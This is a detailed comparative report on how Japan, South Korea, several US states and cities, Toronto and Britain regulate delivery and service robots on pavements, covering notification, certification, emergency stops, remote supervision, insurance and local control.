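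## What do East Asian laws require?

The European Union regulates how robots are built and leaves most traffic rules to its member states, whereas Japan and South Korea began by regulating robots' use of pavements. In 2023, both countries changed their laws to allow delivery robots on pavements nationwide. Japan requires companies to notify the authorities before operating a robot, while South Korea requires them to have the robot tested and certified first.

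### Japan's remote-operated small vehicle

An amendment to Japan's Road Traffic Act took effect on 1 April 2023 and created the "remote-operated small vehicle", which carries people or goods and can be operated from a distance. According to the Japanese government's overview of the amendment, it may be at most 120 cm long, 70 cm wide and 120 cm high, not counting sensors, cameras and headrests. That is about the size allowed for an electric wheelchair. It must have an electric motor, have no sharp projections that could hurt a pedestrian, and be unable to exceed 6 km/h.

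The speed rule limits how fast the machine is able to go, so it applies in every mode. The German park robot described earlier kept to its target speed only when it drove itself. The Japanese criteria include no weight limit, so a 200-kilogram robot qualifies if it is small enough. At 6 km/h, it has about 280 joules of kinetic energy, five times as much as a 40-kilogram robot at the same speed.

Like pedestrians, the vehicle travels on the pavement, on a marked strip at the side of the road, or along the right-hand edge if the road has neither. It follows pedestrian signals, uses pedestrian crossings, and has to give way to people on foot.

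The definition covers only vehicles for transport, so patrol and sweeping robots seem to fall outside it, as do delivery robots that are too wide or too fast. Such robots can still run trials with a road-use permit. The Kagoshima Prefectural Police set out criteria for these permits in a separate notice in June 2023.

### Why a remote stop is not enough

The amendment defines remote operation as giving a vehicle commands from a distance by telecommunication. The Kagoshima police in March 2023 and the Shimane police in November 2024 explained this definition to their officers in nearly identical wording, probably because both drew on guidance from the National Police Agency.

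Both forces write that a robot does not qualify if a person can only stop it, and not steer it, from a distance. The remote operator must be able to drive it forwards and backwards, turn it left and right, and speed it up and slow it down. "From a distance" means too far away to stop the vehicle immediately, which the police put at more than about one or two metres. Someone walking closer to the robot than that counts as a pedestrian, much like a person pushing a wheelchair, and the company then does not have to notify anybody.

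A robot may also slow down, stop or swerve by itself when its sensors detect an obstacle, as long as this automation plays a supporting role. Fully automatic driving does not count as remote operation. The police describe it as driving in which a program performs every manoeuvre and nobody can operate the vehicle remotely.

Many delivery robots fall between the two descriptions. A robot that covers 99% of its distance without help, as Baemin reports for its fleet in Seoul, uses automation for much more than support. But if a supervisor can take full control at any time, the robot isn't automatic in the sense that the police exclude. Such a robot probably qualifies, though the wording better fits a person driving with some assistance than one waiting for alerts.

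The Japanese definition is almost the opposite of the European Machinery Regulation, which treats a supervisor as a driver if they steer the robot for any purpose other than moving it to safety. A robot whose supervisors can only approve crossings and trigger stops could clearly fit the European supervisory function but fail the Japanese definition until its maker added steering controls.

A good practical argument for the Japanese rule is that remote steering lets someone move a stranded robot out of a doorway or off a road without waiting for a field worker. However, remote steering is unavailable when the connection fails, which is one of the situations where a robot is most likely to be stranded.

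### The stop button and the lost connection

Every remote-operated small vehicle must have an emergency stop device that meets three conditions:

- A push button triggers it, and a person can easily reach the button from both the front and the rear of the vehicle.
- The button differs clearly from its surroundings in brightness, hue or saturation.
- Pressing it stops the motor immediately.

Shimane's police add that if a vehicle runs after dark, people must be able to identify the button then. They also treat anything that obstructs the button, such as a badly placed parcel, as a reason to intervene.

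The police say this rule exists mainly so that an officer on the street can stop the robot by hand if the operator loses the connection. The button also covers cases where a person is riding or steering the vehicle directly and the remote function switches on by mistake. Nothing restricts the button to officers, so a passer-by who finds it can use it too. The European rules contain no equivalent guarantee for a robot that drives itself.

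The button rule does not specify a stop category or performance level, so it does not set how reliable the button must be. It also refers only to the motor, so a robot that kept rolling down a ramp after its motor stopped would satisfy the wording. Its operator could still breach the general duty not to endanger others.

The company decides how the robot should react to a lost connection. It must describe to the police what the robot does when the connection is lost or slow, but no rule sets how soon or where the robot must stop.

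### What the company has to notify

In Japan, a company must notify the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police, at least one week before it starts or changes a service. One notification covers continued use of the same places. In Osaka, the prefectural police accept the notification only at their headquarters on weekdays, and may refuse it if documents are missing.

Japan requires notification rather than a permit. According to Kagoshima's police, trials had shown that small, slow robots could share the pavement if their operators took certain precautions, so a general ban was unnecessary. Notification is still needed because the person in charge is not beside the robot, and the police need to know in advance where to find them.

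The company therefore reports its own name and address, the places where the robot will run, the location and telephone number of the control room, and the equipment and staff used for remote operation. It also gives the robot's size and top speed and the position of the stop button. Shimane's officers have to ask for considerably more detail about supervision:

- what controls the operator uses, and how the operator learns that somebody has pressed the stop button;
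- how the robot behaves when the connection is slow or lost;
- how many operators and assistants there are, and who goes to the scene in an emergency;
- the largest number of robots that one person may operate;
- what training operators receive, and how the company can establish afterwards who was operating a particular robot.

This list covers many of the points that European machinery law leaves open, but it sets no minimum standards. A company that assigns twenty robots to one person has to report the number but does not have to show that the person can cope. Officers do have to check that operators can always meet their legal duty to control the vehicle safely, and give guidance if they have doubts, so a very high number might at least lead them to raise it with the company.

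The technical documents get even less scrutiny. According to Shimane's police, they are meant to let officers know in advance what kind of vehicle will be on the road, so that police can stop it or give suitable instructions if necessary, and not to examine whether the machine is safe. The office that receives the form checks it for gaps and other formal errors, then issues a number that the company must display on the robot next to an official sign.

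### Private inspection

Under the rules, the robot's safety certificate can come from a non-profit association or foundation set up to review whether such vehicles can travel safely by remote operation. The Robot Delivery Association offers this review, and Osaka's police name it as an example of such a body.

The association tests against safety standards that the industry wrote for itself. According to its presentation *遠隔操作型小型車の安全基準適合審査について* (Robot Delivery Association, 2023), the applicant submits specifications and its own test data, the association carries out confirmation tests on a test site, and its evaluation department decides whether the vehicle meets the standards. An applicant that fails can revise its documents and try again.

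The review covers the robot, the remote-control equipment and how they work together. A company that changes the combination needs a new review. If it uses the same robot in a different environment or changes how it runs the service, the association examines the difference. This is an advantage over a certificate for the robot alone, because a robot that is safe with one control station may respond too slowly to another.

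The certificate is voluntary under the traffic law, though customers, insurers or a cautious city might require it. Shimane's police also accept other objective documents, such as the manufacturer's specification sheet, so a company could put a robot on the pavement without an independent test of its brakes.

### What the police can do on the street

Japanese law gives the authorities most of their influence over a robot once it is running. Police officers may stop or move a robot to prevent danger. They may also instruct the operator how to drive it, in person if the operator is visible, and otherwise by telephone or through the robot's speaker and microphone. An operator who disobeys commits an offence. In Shimane, officers have to ask headquarters for the operator's telephone number, which could take too long if the robot is standing in traffic, but they may stop or move the robot without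 contacting the operator first.

Shimane's instruction lists the situations in which officers should step in. Several of them deal with problems that the safety standards leave open:

| Situation | What the officer tells the operator |
|---|---|
| The robot has stopped on a road, neither finishing the crossing nor turning back | Finish crossing or turn back |
| It sounds a signal or flashes a light to make pedestrians move | Stop doing so |
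| It passes close to a pedestrian without slowing down | Keep a safe distance or slow down |
| It blocks pedestrians while somebody loads or unloads it | Load and unload where it obstructs nobody |
| It is less than 50 centimetres tall and hard to see | Make it visible from all sides |
| It drives on snow or ice without protection against slipping | Fit such protection, or wait for safer conditions |
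| The operator is drunk | Hand over to another operator |

The row about signals would rule out the honking and recorded requests that Cheon and Shin observed in Seoul.

The first row gives a clear rule for a difficult case in fail-safe design, a fault halfway over a crossing. A robot that stops there is in the wrong, even if its safety chain worked as designed. Shimane's police go further for railway crossings and roads with at least three lanes in one direction. If a robot stops there and endangers somebody, the authorities may act against the company as well as instruct the operator. But an instruction to finish crossing only helps if somebody can still drive the robot. If the connection or a motor has failed, the officer has to move it by hand.

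The public safety commission can order the company to stop remote operation until it has solved a problem. It can do so, for example, after an injury, if the robot ignored a red light, or if an offence is repeated after an earlier instruction, even by a different operator. The company is also responsible for people it does not employ, such as a contractor's operators. European machinery law has no such rule. The company must first have a chance to explain itself, so an order takes longer than an officer's intervention.

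To find out what happened, the police may enter the control room and demand records, including the history of remote commands and connections, the robot's past positions, the operators' duty roster and detailed software specifications. Such records could settle a dispute like the one over the robot's movements after the Tallinn collision.

### Japan's plans for faster robots

Small robots that travel at walking speed make few deliveries an hour. In July 2024 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) set up a working group on larger, faster robots, and METI's *Future Perspectives on Autonomous Delivery Robots Compiled* (2025) summarises the group's report. The group considered home deliveries, mobile shops and transport between businesses. One example is a robot that is smaller than Japan's smallest class of car and would travel at up to 20 km/h on the left-hand side of the road.

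That would move the robot from the pavement into traffic with bicycles and cars. It would frighten fewer pedestrians, but its response to a fault would matter more, because almost anywhere it stopped in traffic would be dangerous.

The report describes what industry wants and does not change the law. METI stressed that Japan had no clear definition of such robots, and that showing two of them at a press event did not guarantee that they would be allowed on public roads. The roadmap provides for three years of intensive trials, until early 2028, and detailed talks between ministries on how to introduce the robots. Faster robots remain outside the category that needs only a notification.

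### South Korea drops the human escort

South Korea used to ban robots from pavements, and companies could only run them under temporary exemptions known as the regulatory sandbox. At first, a member of staff had to walk beside each robot. This made the robots safer, since somebody could grab them, but it required as many staff as robots. Companies complained that they could neither enlarge their fleets nor collect enough data.

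South Korea's prime minister visited the robot maker Robotis in June 2022 and promised to relax the rules. In July the industry ministry announced that it had agreed with the police to drop the human escort requirement (Lee, *Government to Lift Delivery Robot Regulations*). Companies whose robots could be controlled entirely remotely were to name a remote manager, who could oversee several robots at once.

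At least one self-driving mobility service still needed a human escort. Its trial approval from July 2023 required a designated member of staff on site (Smart City Korea, 2023). The operator also had to take out insurance and stop driving immediately after an accident. The route had to be wide enough for people to walk, with bad surfaces and high kerbs repaired and information signs along the way.

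### The Intelligent Robots Act

South Korea's parliament replaced the exemptions with a general rule by amending the Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Partial amendment bill for the intelligent robot development and distribution promotion act* dates the adoption to 16 May 2023 and the entry into force to 17 November. Outdoor robots that weigh up to 500 kilograms and have a top speed of no more than 15 km/h are eligible for an "operational safety certification". A certified robot has the legal status of a pedestrian and may use pavements throughout the country. It must obey the same traffic rules as people on foot, including stopping at red lights, according to Daum's *Robots can now legally roam Korea's sidewalks*.

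Pedestrian status probably helps a robot at crossings, where drivers would have to treat it as they treat a person. It is less useful for deciding whether the robot or a person nearby must give way, because pedestrians have equal rights. Japan avoids this problem by requiring the robot to give way.

The Korean limits also allow much more dangerous machines. A 500-kilogram robot at 15 km/h has about 4,300 joules of kinetic energy, nearly 80 times as much as a 40-kilogram robot at 6 km/h, and it needs about three times as much clear distance ahead to stop for an approaching person. However, the maximum weight and speed may not apply together. The blog gca-korea reports that the speed limit falls from 15 to 5 km/h as weight increases, and that the maximum width is 80 centimetres. A blog is a weak source for a legal limit, but the reported rule makes sense, since a 500-kilogram robot at 5 km/h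 has only about 480 joules of kinetic energy.

Robots in use stay well below the maximum. Smart City Korea's *Autonomous Outdoor Delivery Robot* lists three models, from Robotis, Neubility and Woowa Brothers, that are 55 to 62 centimetres wide and have top speeds of 5.7 to 9 km/h. All three are narrow enough for Japan, but only the slowest meets its speed limit.

The Act makes insurance compulsory. The contents list published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2025) shows a separate article on insurance, next to those on certification and on withdrawing a certificate. Insurance matters because a small start-up may not be able to pay for the treatment of someone whose hip its robot has broken.

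### The sixteen tests

The Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement (KIRIA), a public body, examines robots on 16 points, all of which a robot must meet to receive the certificate. Asia Economy's *Newbility Expands Nationwide with Safety-Certified Autonomous Robots* lists six of them: speed control, emergency stop, obstacle detection, crossing roads at pedestrian crossings, staying within the permitted operating zone, and control devices. The blog also lists dynamic stability.

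Emergency stop, obstacle detection and speed control are safety functions that an engineer would expect on such a list. The pedestrian crossing test is more unusual, since ISO's draft standard for service robots has no requirements for taking part in road traffic. Staying in the operating zone also matters for safety, because a robot that strays onto a road or a steep ramp is outside the conditions its maker designed it for.

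The industry ministry sets the procedure and standards by notice, which TÜV Rheinland's *Procedures and Standards for Outdoor Mobile Robot Operation Safety Certification* identifies as No. 2025-021. Press reports on certified robots name the tests but not what a robot must do to pass them, including how quickly it has to stop after someone presses the button, what a remote operator must be able to do, and how long the robot may keep driving after it loses its connection. A pedestrian who reads that a robot has passed all 16 tests therefore learns little about how it will behave in these situations.

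### What a certificate can exclude

A Korean certificate comes with conditions, which can be strict. Hyundai Motor received its first certificate on 22 June 2026 for the MobED Pro, a wheeled platform for deliveries, patrols and other outdoor work. *HyundaiMotor’s Robot Hits the Streets* (Shin, 2026) reports registered limits of 75 centimetres in width, 132.5 kilograms in weight and 10 km/h in speed. The robot may not operate on slopes steeper than 10 degrees, and its speed limit on slopes is 5.86 km/h.

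The limit on slopes exists because gravity works against the brakes, by about 1.7 m/s² on a 10-degree descent. A robot that brakes at 2 m/s² on level ground, the value used in earlier examples, would slow at only about 0.3 m/s² on that descent. It would need about 4.5 metres to stop from 5.86 km/h and 13 metres from 10 km/h. The MobED Pro may well brake harder, but the example shows why one speed limit for the whole route would be a poor rule. In their guidance, Japan's police merely tell operators to slow down on steep descents.

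The MobED Pro may not use pedestrian crossings because Hyundai applied without the crossing test, according to an official at KIRIA. A maker can leave out a test and accept a narrower permission, but the robot must pass every test it takes. The MobED Pro's remote control also works only over short-range radio, so the operator has to stay within sight of the robot. Shin expects the MobED Pro to start in factories, parks, campuses and resorts, where there are few crossings and staff are nearby.

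Keeping Hyundai's robot off roads is sensible for safety, because Hyundai has not shown that the robot can cross them. But the outcome is confusing for the public, because certified robots with the same legal status can have very different permissions, and a passer-by who sees one at a kerb cannot tell whether it is allowed to cross.

Certification also takes time and money. *대구시, 실외이동로봇 안전인증 문턱 낮춘다* (김, 2026) reports that Daegu city offers small companies free technical help and pays 80% of the certification fee, citing the complicated procedure, the expense and a shortage of test facilities. Under the programme, KIRIA checks robots before the official examination. An institute that helps applicants prepare and then judges them could become too lenient. Excluding models already under examination, as the programme does, reduces this risk, but KIRIA may still examine a robot a few months after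 checking it.

Legged robots fit the scheme badly because its tests assume wheels, as 방 (2026) explains in *마음AI, 4족보행 로봇 보행자도로 순찰 규제특례 심의*. A walking robot constantly changes its posture and its points of contact with the ground, and it can tip over, slip or touch somebody in mid-step. The company Maum AI wants six four-legged robots to patrol riverside paths and parks in Cheonan, where they would warn people about rising water and report anyone lying injured to a control centre. It therefore applied for an exemption, which a government committee discussed on 13 October 2026. The patrols may begin only once the exemption is final and the company has met its conditions. Legged robots, which may fall when the power goes off, thus have to go through the regulatory sandbox, which wheeled robots no longer need.

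### Notification or certification

Under notification, the company is responsible for judging whether its robot is safe, and the authorities make sure they can find and stop the robot. Under certification, an outside body judges its safety instead.

| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first trip | Notify the commission at least a week ahead | Obtain a certificate |
| Who examines the robot | The maker, or a private association if the company chooses | KIRIA |
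| What the authorities check | Whether the form is complete, and how the company organises remote operation | How the robot performs in up to 16 tests |
| Main limits | 6 km/h; 120 × 70 × 120 cm | 15 km/h; 500 kg |
| Where the robot may go | The places notified | Pavements nationwide, within the certificate's conditions |
| Insurance | Not among the items to notify | Compulsory |

The difference in speed partly explains the difference in scrutiny, because an untested robot can do far less harm at 6 km/h than at 15 km/h. Japan would almost certainly have to add a brake inspection to its paperwork check if it extended the check to robots travelling at 20 km/h.

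Authorities in Japan and Korea each also learn something that the other may miss. A Japanese commission learns how many robots one person operates and who will come if one breaks down, but it may have only the manufacturer's assurance that the stop function works. The Korean institute has seen the robot stop, but none of the seven publicly named tests covers how many supervisors are on duty at a given time, which can determine how long a stopped robot blocks a ramp. None of those tests clearly replaces the sandbox conditions on pavement width and kerbs either.

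Both systems would have had difficulty preventing the Tallinn accident. Given Starship's record at that crossing, the robot would very probably also have passed a crossing test, unless the examiners had happened to reproduce that evening's conditions. A Japanese notification would not have revealed the weakness either. After the accident, however, a Japanese commission could have demanded the robot's command history and kept the company's robots off the road until the company had corrected the software.

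## What do American, Canadian and British rules require?

The United States has no federal equivalent of Europe's Machinery Regulation, which sets general safety requirements for service robots. State traffic laws cover some robots, almost all of them delivery robots, and elsewhere cities and counties write their own rules. Canada and Britain have no nationwide permission like Estonia's or South Korea's, so much there depends on local councils.

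### State laws on delivery robots

Virginia passed the first American law on delivery robots in 2017. The Virginia General Assembly's *Electric personal delivery devices; operation on sidewalks and shared-use paths* (2017) covered electric devices that weighed less than 50 pounds (23 kg) without cargo and had a top speed of 10 mph (16 km/h). The operator's agent, the person who navigated the robot, had to be at least 16. The Code of Virginia's *Electric personal delivery devices* (2017) allowed a robot on a pavement only while an operator was "actively controlling or monitoring" it. On a strict reading, a person who supervised twenty robots and looked only at the one that had sent an alert would not have met this condition for the other nineteen.

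Virginia's legislature rewrote the section in 2020, and the current Code of Virginia section, *Personal delivery devices*, no longer contains the monitoring duty. It still limits speed on pavements to 10 mph, and it requires a device number, a visible way to identify the operator, and insurance. Robots may also drive at the side of roads with a speed limit of up to 25 mph if no pavement is available.

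The Texas Transportation Code's *Personal Delivery and Mobile Carrying Devices* requires a human agent of the company to have "the capability to monitor or exercise physical control" over the robot. Another provision requires that the robot "be monitored or controlled", but only as the first provision describes, so a company could argue that somebody only needs to be able to monitor it. The Revised Code of Washington (2022) is stricter, allowing a robot to operate only if an operator "is controlling or monitoring" it.

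| | Virginia | Texas | Pennsylvania | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed on pavements | 10 mph (16 km/h) | 10 mph; cities may lower it to 7 | 12 mph (19 km/h) | 6 mph (10 km/h) |
| Weight without cargo | Under 50 lb (23 kg) in the 2017 act | No limit | Up to 550 lb (250 kg) | Under 120 lb (54 kg) |
| Remote person | No monitoring duty in the section since 2020 | Must be able to monitor or control | Must monitor and be able to override, after an initial phase with an operator nearby | Must control or monitor |
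| Liability insurance | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 per incident | $100,000 |

With the reaction time, deceleration and walking speed used earlier, a robot at 10 mph needs about 10 metres of clear space to stop for a person walking towards it, and one at 12 mph needs almost 14. A 250-kilogram robot at 12 mph has about 3,600 joules of kinetic energy, roughly 64 times as much as a 40-kilogram robot at 6 km/h. None of the four states ties its speed limit to the range of the robot's sensors.

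Virginia requires $100,000 of insurance for the "combined operations" of all the robots under an operator's control, so a company could apparently insure its whole fleet for that amount. Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Insurance and liability* (2026) requires the same amount per incident. In the United States, treating one serious injury can cost more than $100,000.

### What a "controlled stop" means

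Virginia and Texas both require a braking system that can bring the robot to "a controlled stop", and a bill in the Kentucky General Assembly (2026) repeats the phrase. The Texas chapter does not define it. In machinery standards, it refers to powered braking (stop categories 1 and 2). That definition would exclude a spring brake that engages when the battery dies, which legislators can hardly have intended. They probably meant that the robot should stop without skidding or tipping over.

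Pennsylvania's wording is more concrete. Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Equipment* (2020) requires brakes that bring the robot to "a complete stop" from speeds up to 25 mph, the limit for robots on roads and hard shoulders there. But the provision gives no stopping distance. At the deceleration of 2 m/s² used earlier, a robot needs about 31 metres to stop from 25 mph on level ground. On a 10-degree descent, the same brakes would need more than 200 metres. A witness raised this point in written testimony to the Pennsylvania General Assembly (2020) and asked that robots on Pittsburgh's roads be able to stop on a slope.

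Virginia and Texas do not prescribe what a robot should do after a fault or a lost connection. Virginia forbids a robot to block a public right of way, and Texas forbids it to obstruct other traffic unreasonably. A robot that breaks down across a wheelchair ramp probably violates both rules, but neither sets a deadline for removing it.

Pennsylvania asks for more in the application that a company submits to the state's transport department, PennDOT. According to the statute as FindLaw publishes it, the application has to describe:

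- how a police officer or other emergency responder can stop or disable the robot;
- how the company trains its remote operators;
- how staff will clear a disabled robot from a road or pavement after an accident;
- when the company will inspect and maintain its robots.

The robot must have the equipment needed for the first of these and must display a telephone number. Japanese police collect similar information, but unlike them, PennDOT can refuse permission. A company applying for renewal must also report how many trips each robot made in the past year and any accidents that caused injury or damage. PennDOT could use these figures to calculate an accident rate per trip, which no public dataset appears to include.

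### Georgia raises its speed limit

The law review note *HB 1009* summarises Georgia's earlier law on remotely operated delivery robots as covering speed, weight, parking, insurance and local fines. The state revised that law in 2026 with a bill the governor signed on 11 May, according to BillSponsor's *Georgia House Bill 986* (2026).

The Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 986* (2026) raises the speed limit on pavements and crossings from 4 to 7 mph (6.4 to 11.3 km/h). Its sponsor, Todd Jones, presented it as a way to balance convenience and safety, and WSB-TV (2026) called the 7 mph limit a cap, which made the change sound stricter than it was. With the same example values, a robot needs 3.3 metres to stop for an approaching person at the old limit and 6.4 metres at the new one. The 4-metre protective field of SICK's outdoor scanner is therefore long enough for the old limit but not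 for the new one. A company can fit a longer-range sensor or stronger brakes, but the act does not require either.

Jones also wanted robots to cross four- and six-lane roads quickly enough not to hold up traffic, so the act sets a minimum crossing speed of 3.5 feet per second (3.8 km/h), the walking speed that American engineers commonly use to time pedestrian signals. This makes sense for a robot that works properly, but the provision has no exception for faults. A faulty robot would be in breach whether it crawled to the kerb at 2 km/h or stopped in the road, so a maker cannot use the provision to decide which response is better.

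The robot must now also make a sound when it comes within six feet (1.8 metres) of a vehicle, a pedestrian or a wheelchair user. At 7 mph it covers that distance in about 0.6 seconds, so most people would not have time to react if the sound started only then. Police in Shimane, Japan, however, tell operators not to use signals to make pedestrians move. A robot could follow both rules if its sound only announced its presence, but pedestrians may find it hard to tell an announcement from a demand to move.

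### San Mateo County's permits

San Mateo County in California has adopted rules, including a permit system, for autonomous robots inside shops, restaurants and other businesses open to the public, which state delivery laws do not cover. Ray Mueller, an elected member of the county's board, proposed the rules because he expected humanoid robots to arrive from Asia. Cartwright (2026) reports in *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots* that Mueller was worried about jobs and about battery fires, which keep reheating and need special firefighting equipment. In its August resolution, the board noted that California had no "comprehensive regulatory framework" for humanoid robots in business, according to KQED. The board voted 4–0 in September to advance the permit system (The Almanac, *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots*, 2026), and the ordinance took effect on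 29 October 2026.

The ordinance applies only in the county's unincorporated areas, meaning land outside any city's limits. The National Law Review describes a covered robot as an untethered, at least partly autonomous machine that "mimics, replaces, or supplements human movement or activity" at a business that serves the public. This broad definition would include a supermarket cleaning robot as well as a humanoid waiter. The ordinance excludes stationary kiosks, machines on fixed paths, toys under 30 pounds and robots used only in private homes. It focuses on the business's premises, so it probably has little effect on delivery robots once they are out on the pavement.

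A business needs a permit for each robot and each location and must renew it every year. The application must include plans for shutting the robot down by hand in an emergency, for battery safety, and for keeping paths accessible. It must also include third-party safety audits, recall notices, and logs of incidents and malfunctions. An auditor could assess the robot against UL 3300.

The shutdown plan may be hardest to write for humanoid robots, the machines that prompted the ordinance. A humanoid falls without power, so the plan has to cover how staff can bring it into a stable position before cutting power, or keep people clear while it falls.

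At least one trained supervisor must be on the premises whenever a robot works in an area open to customers. The supervisor does not have to stand beside the robot and may oversee several, since the rule sets no ratio of supervisors to robots. A supervisor in the kitchen can reach a robot in the dining room sooner than a field worker who has to drive across town, and does not need a working mobile connection to help. However, a supervisor in the kitchen will not prevent a collision in the dining room.

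A business must immediately stop operating a robot if it knows or has reason to believe that the robot has harmed a person or an animal, or after an incident that threatens public safety. It must report to the county's code enforcement office within five business days, and it must also report any incident to which a safety professional responded. It must keep a log of public complaints. A rule like this would have addressed one complaint about the Jersey City accident, that the robot reportedly tried to continue its delivery. However, the rule depends on staff noticing the harm, and five business days is a long time if the same fault could affect identical robots elsewhere.

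The ordinance also requires the business to submit a plan for workers whom the robot displaces. The business may choose to move them to equivalent jobs, give them notice and severance pay, or pay the county a fee. A restaurant may therefore decide against a robot for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Permits, pilots and bans in other cities

San Francisco's supervisors adopted a much tighter system in December 2017. AgriTechTomorrow's *San Francisco to robots* (2017) reports that the city allowed three robots per company and nine in total, limited them to 3 mph, required a human monitor, and confined them to industrial areas where almost nobody lived. The first proposal was an outright ban. SFBay's *Delivery robot regulations advance to board vote* reports that pedestrian groups supported the ban, while the Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed it.

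The Los Angeles Times column *Am I the only one who hates delivery robots?* (2026) lists San Francisco, Chicago and Toronto among the cities with bans. San Francisco's 2017 law was a permit system for testing, though it was of little use to a company that wanted to deliver dinners to homes. "Ban" also describes Chicago poorly, since the city council authorised a pilot in 2022 that was due to run until 2027, and a Serve robot hit a bus shelter there only weeks before the column appeared. Whether a city has forbidden the robots, limited their number or postponed a decision matters to people who share the pavement with them.

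Glendale, next to Los Angeles, went through several of these stages in one year. Serve's robots had been working there since January 2025, and CBS News' *Glendale sees robot delivery fleet boom* reports that their arrival caught the city's leaders off guard. The council first voted 3–2 to prepare a moratorium. Butcher's *Delivery Robots Halted in the City* reports that Ara Najarian, then the mayor, voted against it, arguing that the robots stopped for pedestrians and were "not knocking down disabled people". In July a majority dropped the moratorium and asked for a pilot instead. The council adopted the pilot on 22 September 2026, with two of the five members against.

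According to Butcher's *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras*, the one-year pilot allows two operators 30 robots each once they sign agreements with the city. Either agreement can end on 30 days' notice, even if the company has broken no rule. Councilmember Elen Asatryan, who voted in favour, wanted shorter deadlines for the companies to deal with broken-down robots. A deadline in a contract would be easier to enforce than a general ban on obstruction.

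Serve told CBS News that more than 99% of its deliveries went smoothly. It had made over 17,000 deliveries in Glendale by then, so up to 170 of them may not have gone smoothly. The figure does not show whether the robots in those cases were late or blocked someone's way.

Neighbouring cities can have different rules for the same robots. Butcher reports in *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program* that Los Angeles, Santa Monica and West Hollywood all regulate operating areas, parking, insurance, accessibility and data reporting, but in different ways. Burbank and Pasadena do not permit the robots, according to Ardy Kassakhian, Glendale's current mayor.

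### A person nearby or a person at a screen

Pennsylvania requires on-site supervision first, then remote supervision. In phase 1, Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Definitions* (2020) requires an operator within 30 feet (9 metres) of the robot who can see it. In phase 2, an operator monitors it remotely and must be able to control and override it. According to PennDOT's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, a robot moves to phase 2 automatically after 180 days unless the company agrees to stay in phase 1. By October 2025 PennDOT had listed five authorisations, two of them for phase 2. One of those two, for Philadelphia, went to Avride, the maker of the robot in the Jersey City case.

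Phase 2 begins after 180 days, however well the robots perform and whether they have made ten trips or ten thousand. An operator on foot cannot stay within 30 feet of a robot at 12 mph for long without running hard, so in practice phase 1 robots will often travel at walking pace. In phase 2 the operator no longer has to stay nearby, and the robot can speed up at the same time, so the first 180 days provide little evidence of how it copes at 12 mph.

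The main argument for having a person accompany the robot is that they can see the whole scene, need no mobile connection, and can push the robot off a crossing. Preventing collisions is a weaker argument, because if the companion takes one second to react and press a stop button, a robot at 12 mph travels about 5 metres before it starts to brake and another 7 metres while braking.

But an escort for each robot over a 12-hour day would cost $11.52 per delivery, more than three times the delivery fee, based on the wage and delivery numbers from the cost study described earlier. The witness in Pennsylvania called the 30-foot rule potentially "overly restrictive" and proposed allowing remote operation earlier if a company could show that it was safe. Under this proposal, PennDOT and local authorities could require the companion again if a safety concern arose. That seems better than a fixed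 180 days, because the company would have to demonstrate safety first and could still lose permission later.

California has enacted a fuller model for driverless cars that uses both remote and on-site help. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) describes Senate Bill 1246, most of which becomes operative on 1 July 2028. Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. When a crash or fault immobilises a vehicle or leaves it in the way, the company must immediately send a local technician who can move or tow it by hand. Local authorities can seek up to $10,000 per vehicle if it blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. The company must also be able to handle the largest number of remote sessions that could occur at once, which should shorten the queue after a network failure.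 California already requires a remote human to answer the emergency line within 30 seconds. The company will have to send the state records of technicians' response times and of obstructions, and the state will publish quarterly summaries. None of this applies to pavement robots, but an operator's staff could perform most of these duties for a delivery fleet.

### State or city control

State laws differ most in how much they leave to local government. Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Powers of department* (2025) gives the state's transport department "general and sole regulatory authority". Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Local regulation* (2020) lets a municipality keep robots off a road or pavement only if it finds, after consulting the company, that they would be a hazard there. The company must give the municipality at least 30 days' notice. Texas lets cities regulate robots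 as long as their rules do not contradict the state's chapter. Virginia forbids localities to ban robots from roads that the state has opened to them, but lets them add safety requirements there.

Companies benefit from having one set of rules per state. Around Glendale, for example, a robot with a delivery radius of a mile and a half can reach a city boundary where its permission ends. States can also employ engineers who can judge a braking test, which few small towns can afford. Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians* reports that pedestrian and accessibility advocates and labour unions opposed these bills, while delivery companies such as Amazon and FedEx had largely pushed them. That backing may help to explain why speed and weight limits are generous and insurance sums low.

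Cities know which pavements are too narrow for a wheelchair to pass a stopped robot, and they receive the complaints. They can also react faster: Glendale can cancel an agreement in 30 days, whereas Georgia needed a new act to change a speed limit. *City Council Passes Resolution Calling for Local Control Over Autonomous Vehicles* (The San Diego Voice & Viewpoint, 2026) reports that San Diego's council made a similar case about driverless cars when it called for local control in September 2026. Brakes and responses to a lost connection are the same on every street, so there is little reason for each city to test them separately. But Pennsylvania gives its cities too little control over pavement widths, fleet sizes and deadlines for collecting broken robots, which vary from street to street.

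### Toronto's ban and a trial on the road

In Canada, cities and provinces disagree over the rules. Toronto's council voted in December 2021 to ban automated and remotely controlled delivery devices from pavements and cycle paths, after accessibility advocates warned of the danger to blind and disabled people, older people and children. Ontario's transport ministry had proposed a ten-year pilot that each municipality could choose to join, and the council intended its ban to last until the province acted.

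PennDOT later listed Tiny Mile, a company whose small robots had delivered meals in Toronto, as holding a phase 2 authorisation for Philadelphia.

Toronto has been more open to robots that stay off the pavement. In 2025 the council backed the car-parts maker Magna's trial of small three-wheeled delivery vehicles with a top speed of 32 km/h, under Ontario's programme for testing automated vehicles. They drive on the road, at first with a staffed car following them, so they take no pavement space from wheelchair users. But if one stops after a fault, it blocks a traffic lane, and the person in the following car has to deal with it.

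### Britain's pavement law of 1835

British law on pavement robots is older and less clear. Section 72 of the Highway Act 1835, which still applies in England and Wales, makes it an offence to drive a "carriage of any description" on a pavement beside a road. Modern traffic law treats motor vehicles as carriages, and on the usual reading a self-propelled robot built for the pavement is a motor vehicle, because the pavement is legally part of the road. Parliament has exempted mobility scooters and powered wheelchairs, which may use pavements at up to 4 mph, but the 1835 Act does not exempt delivery robots.

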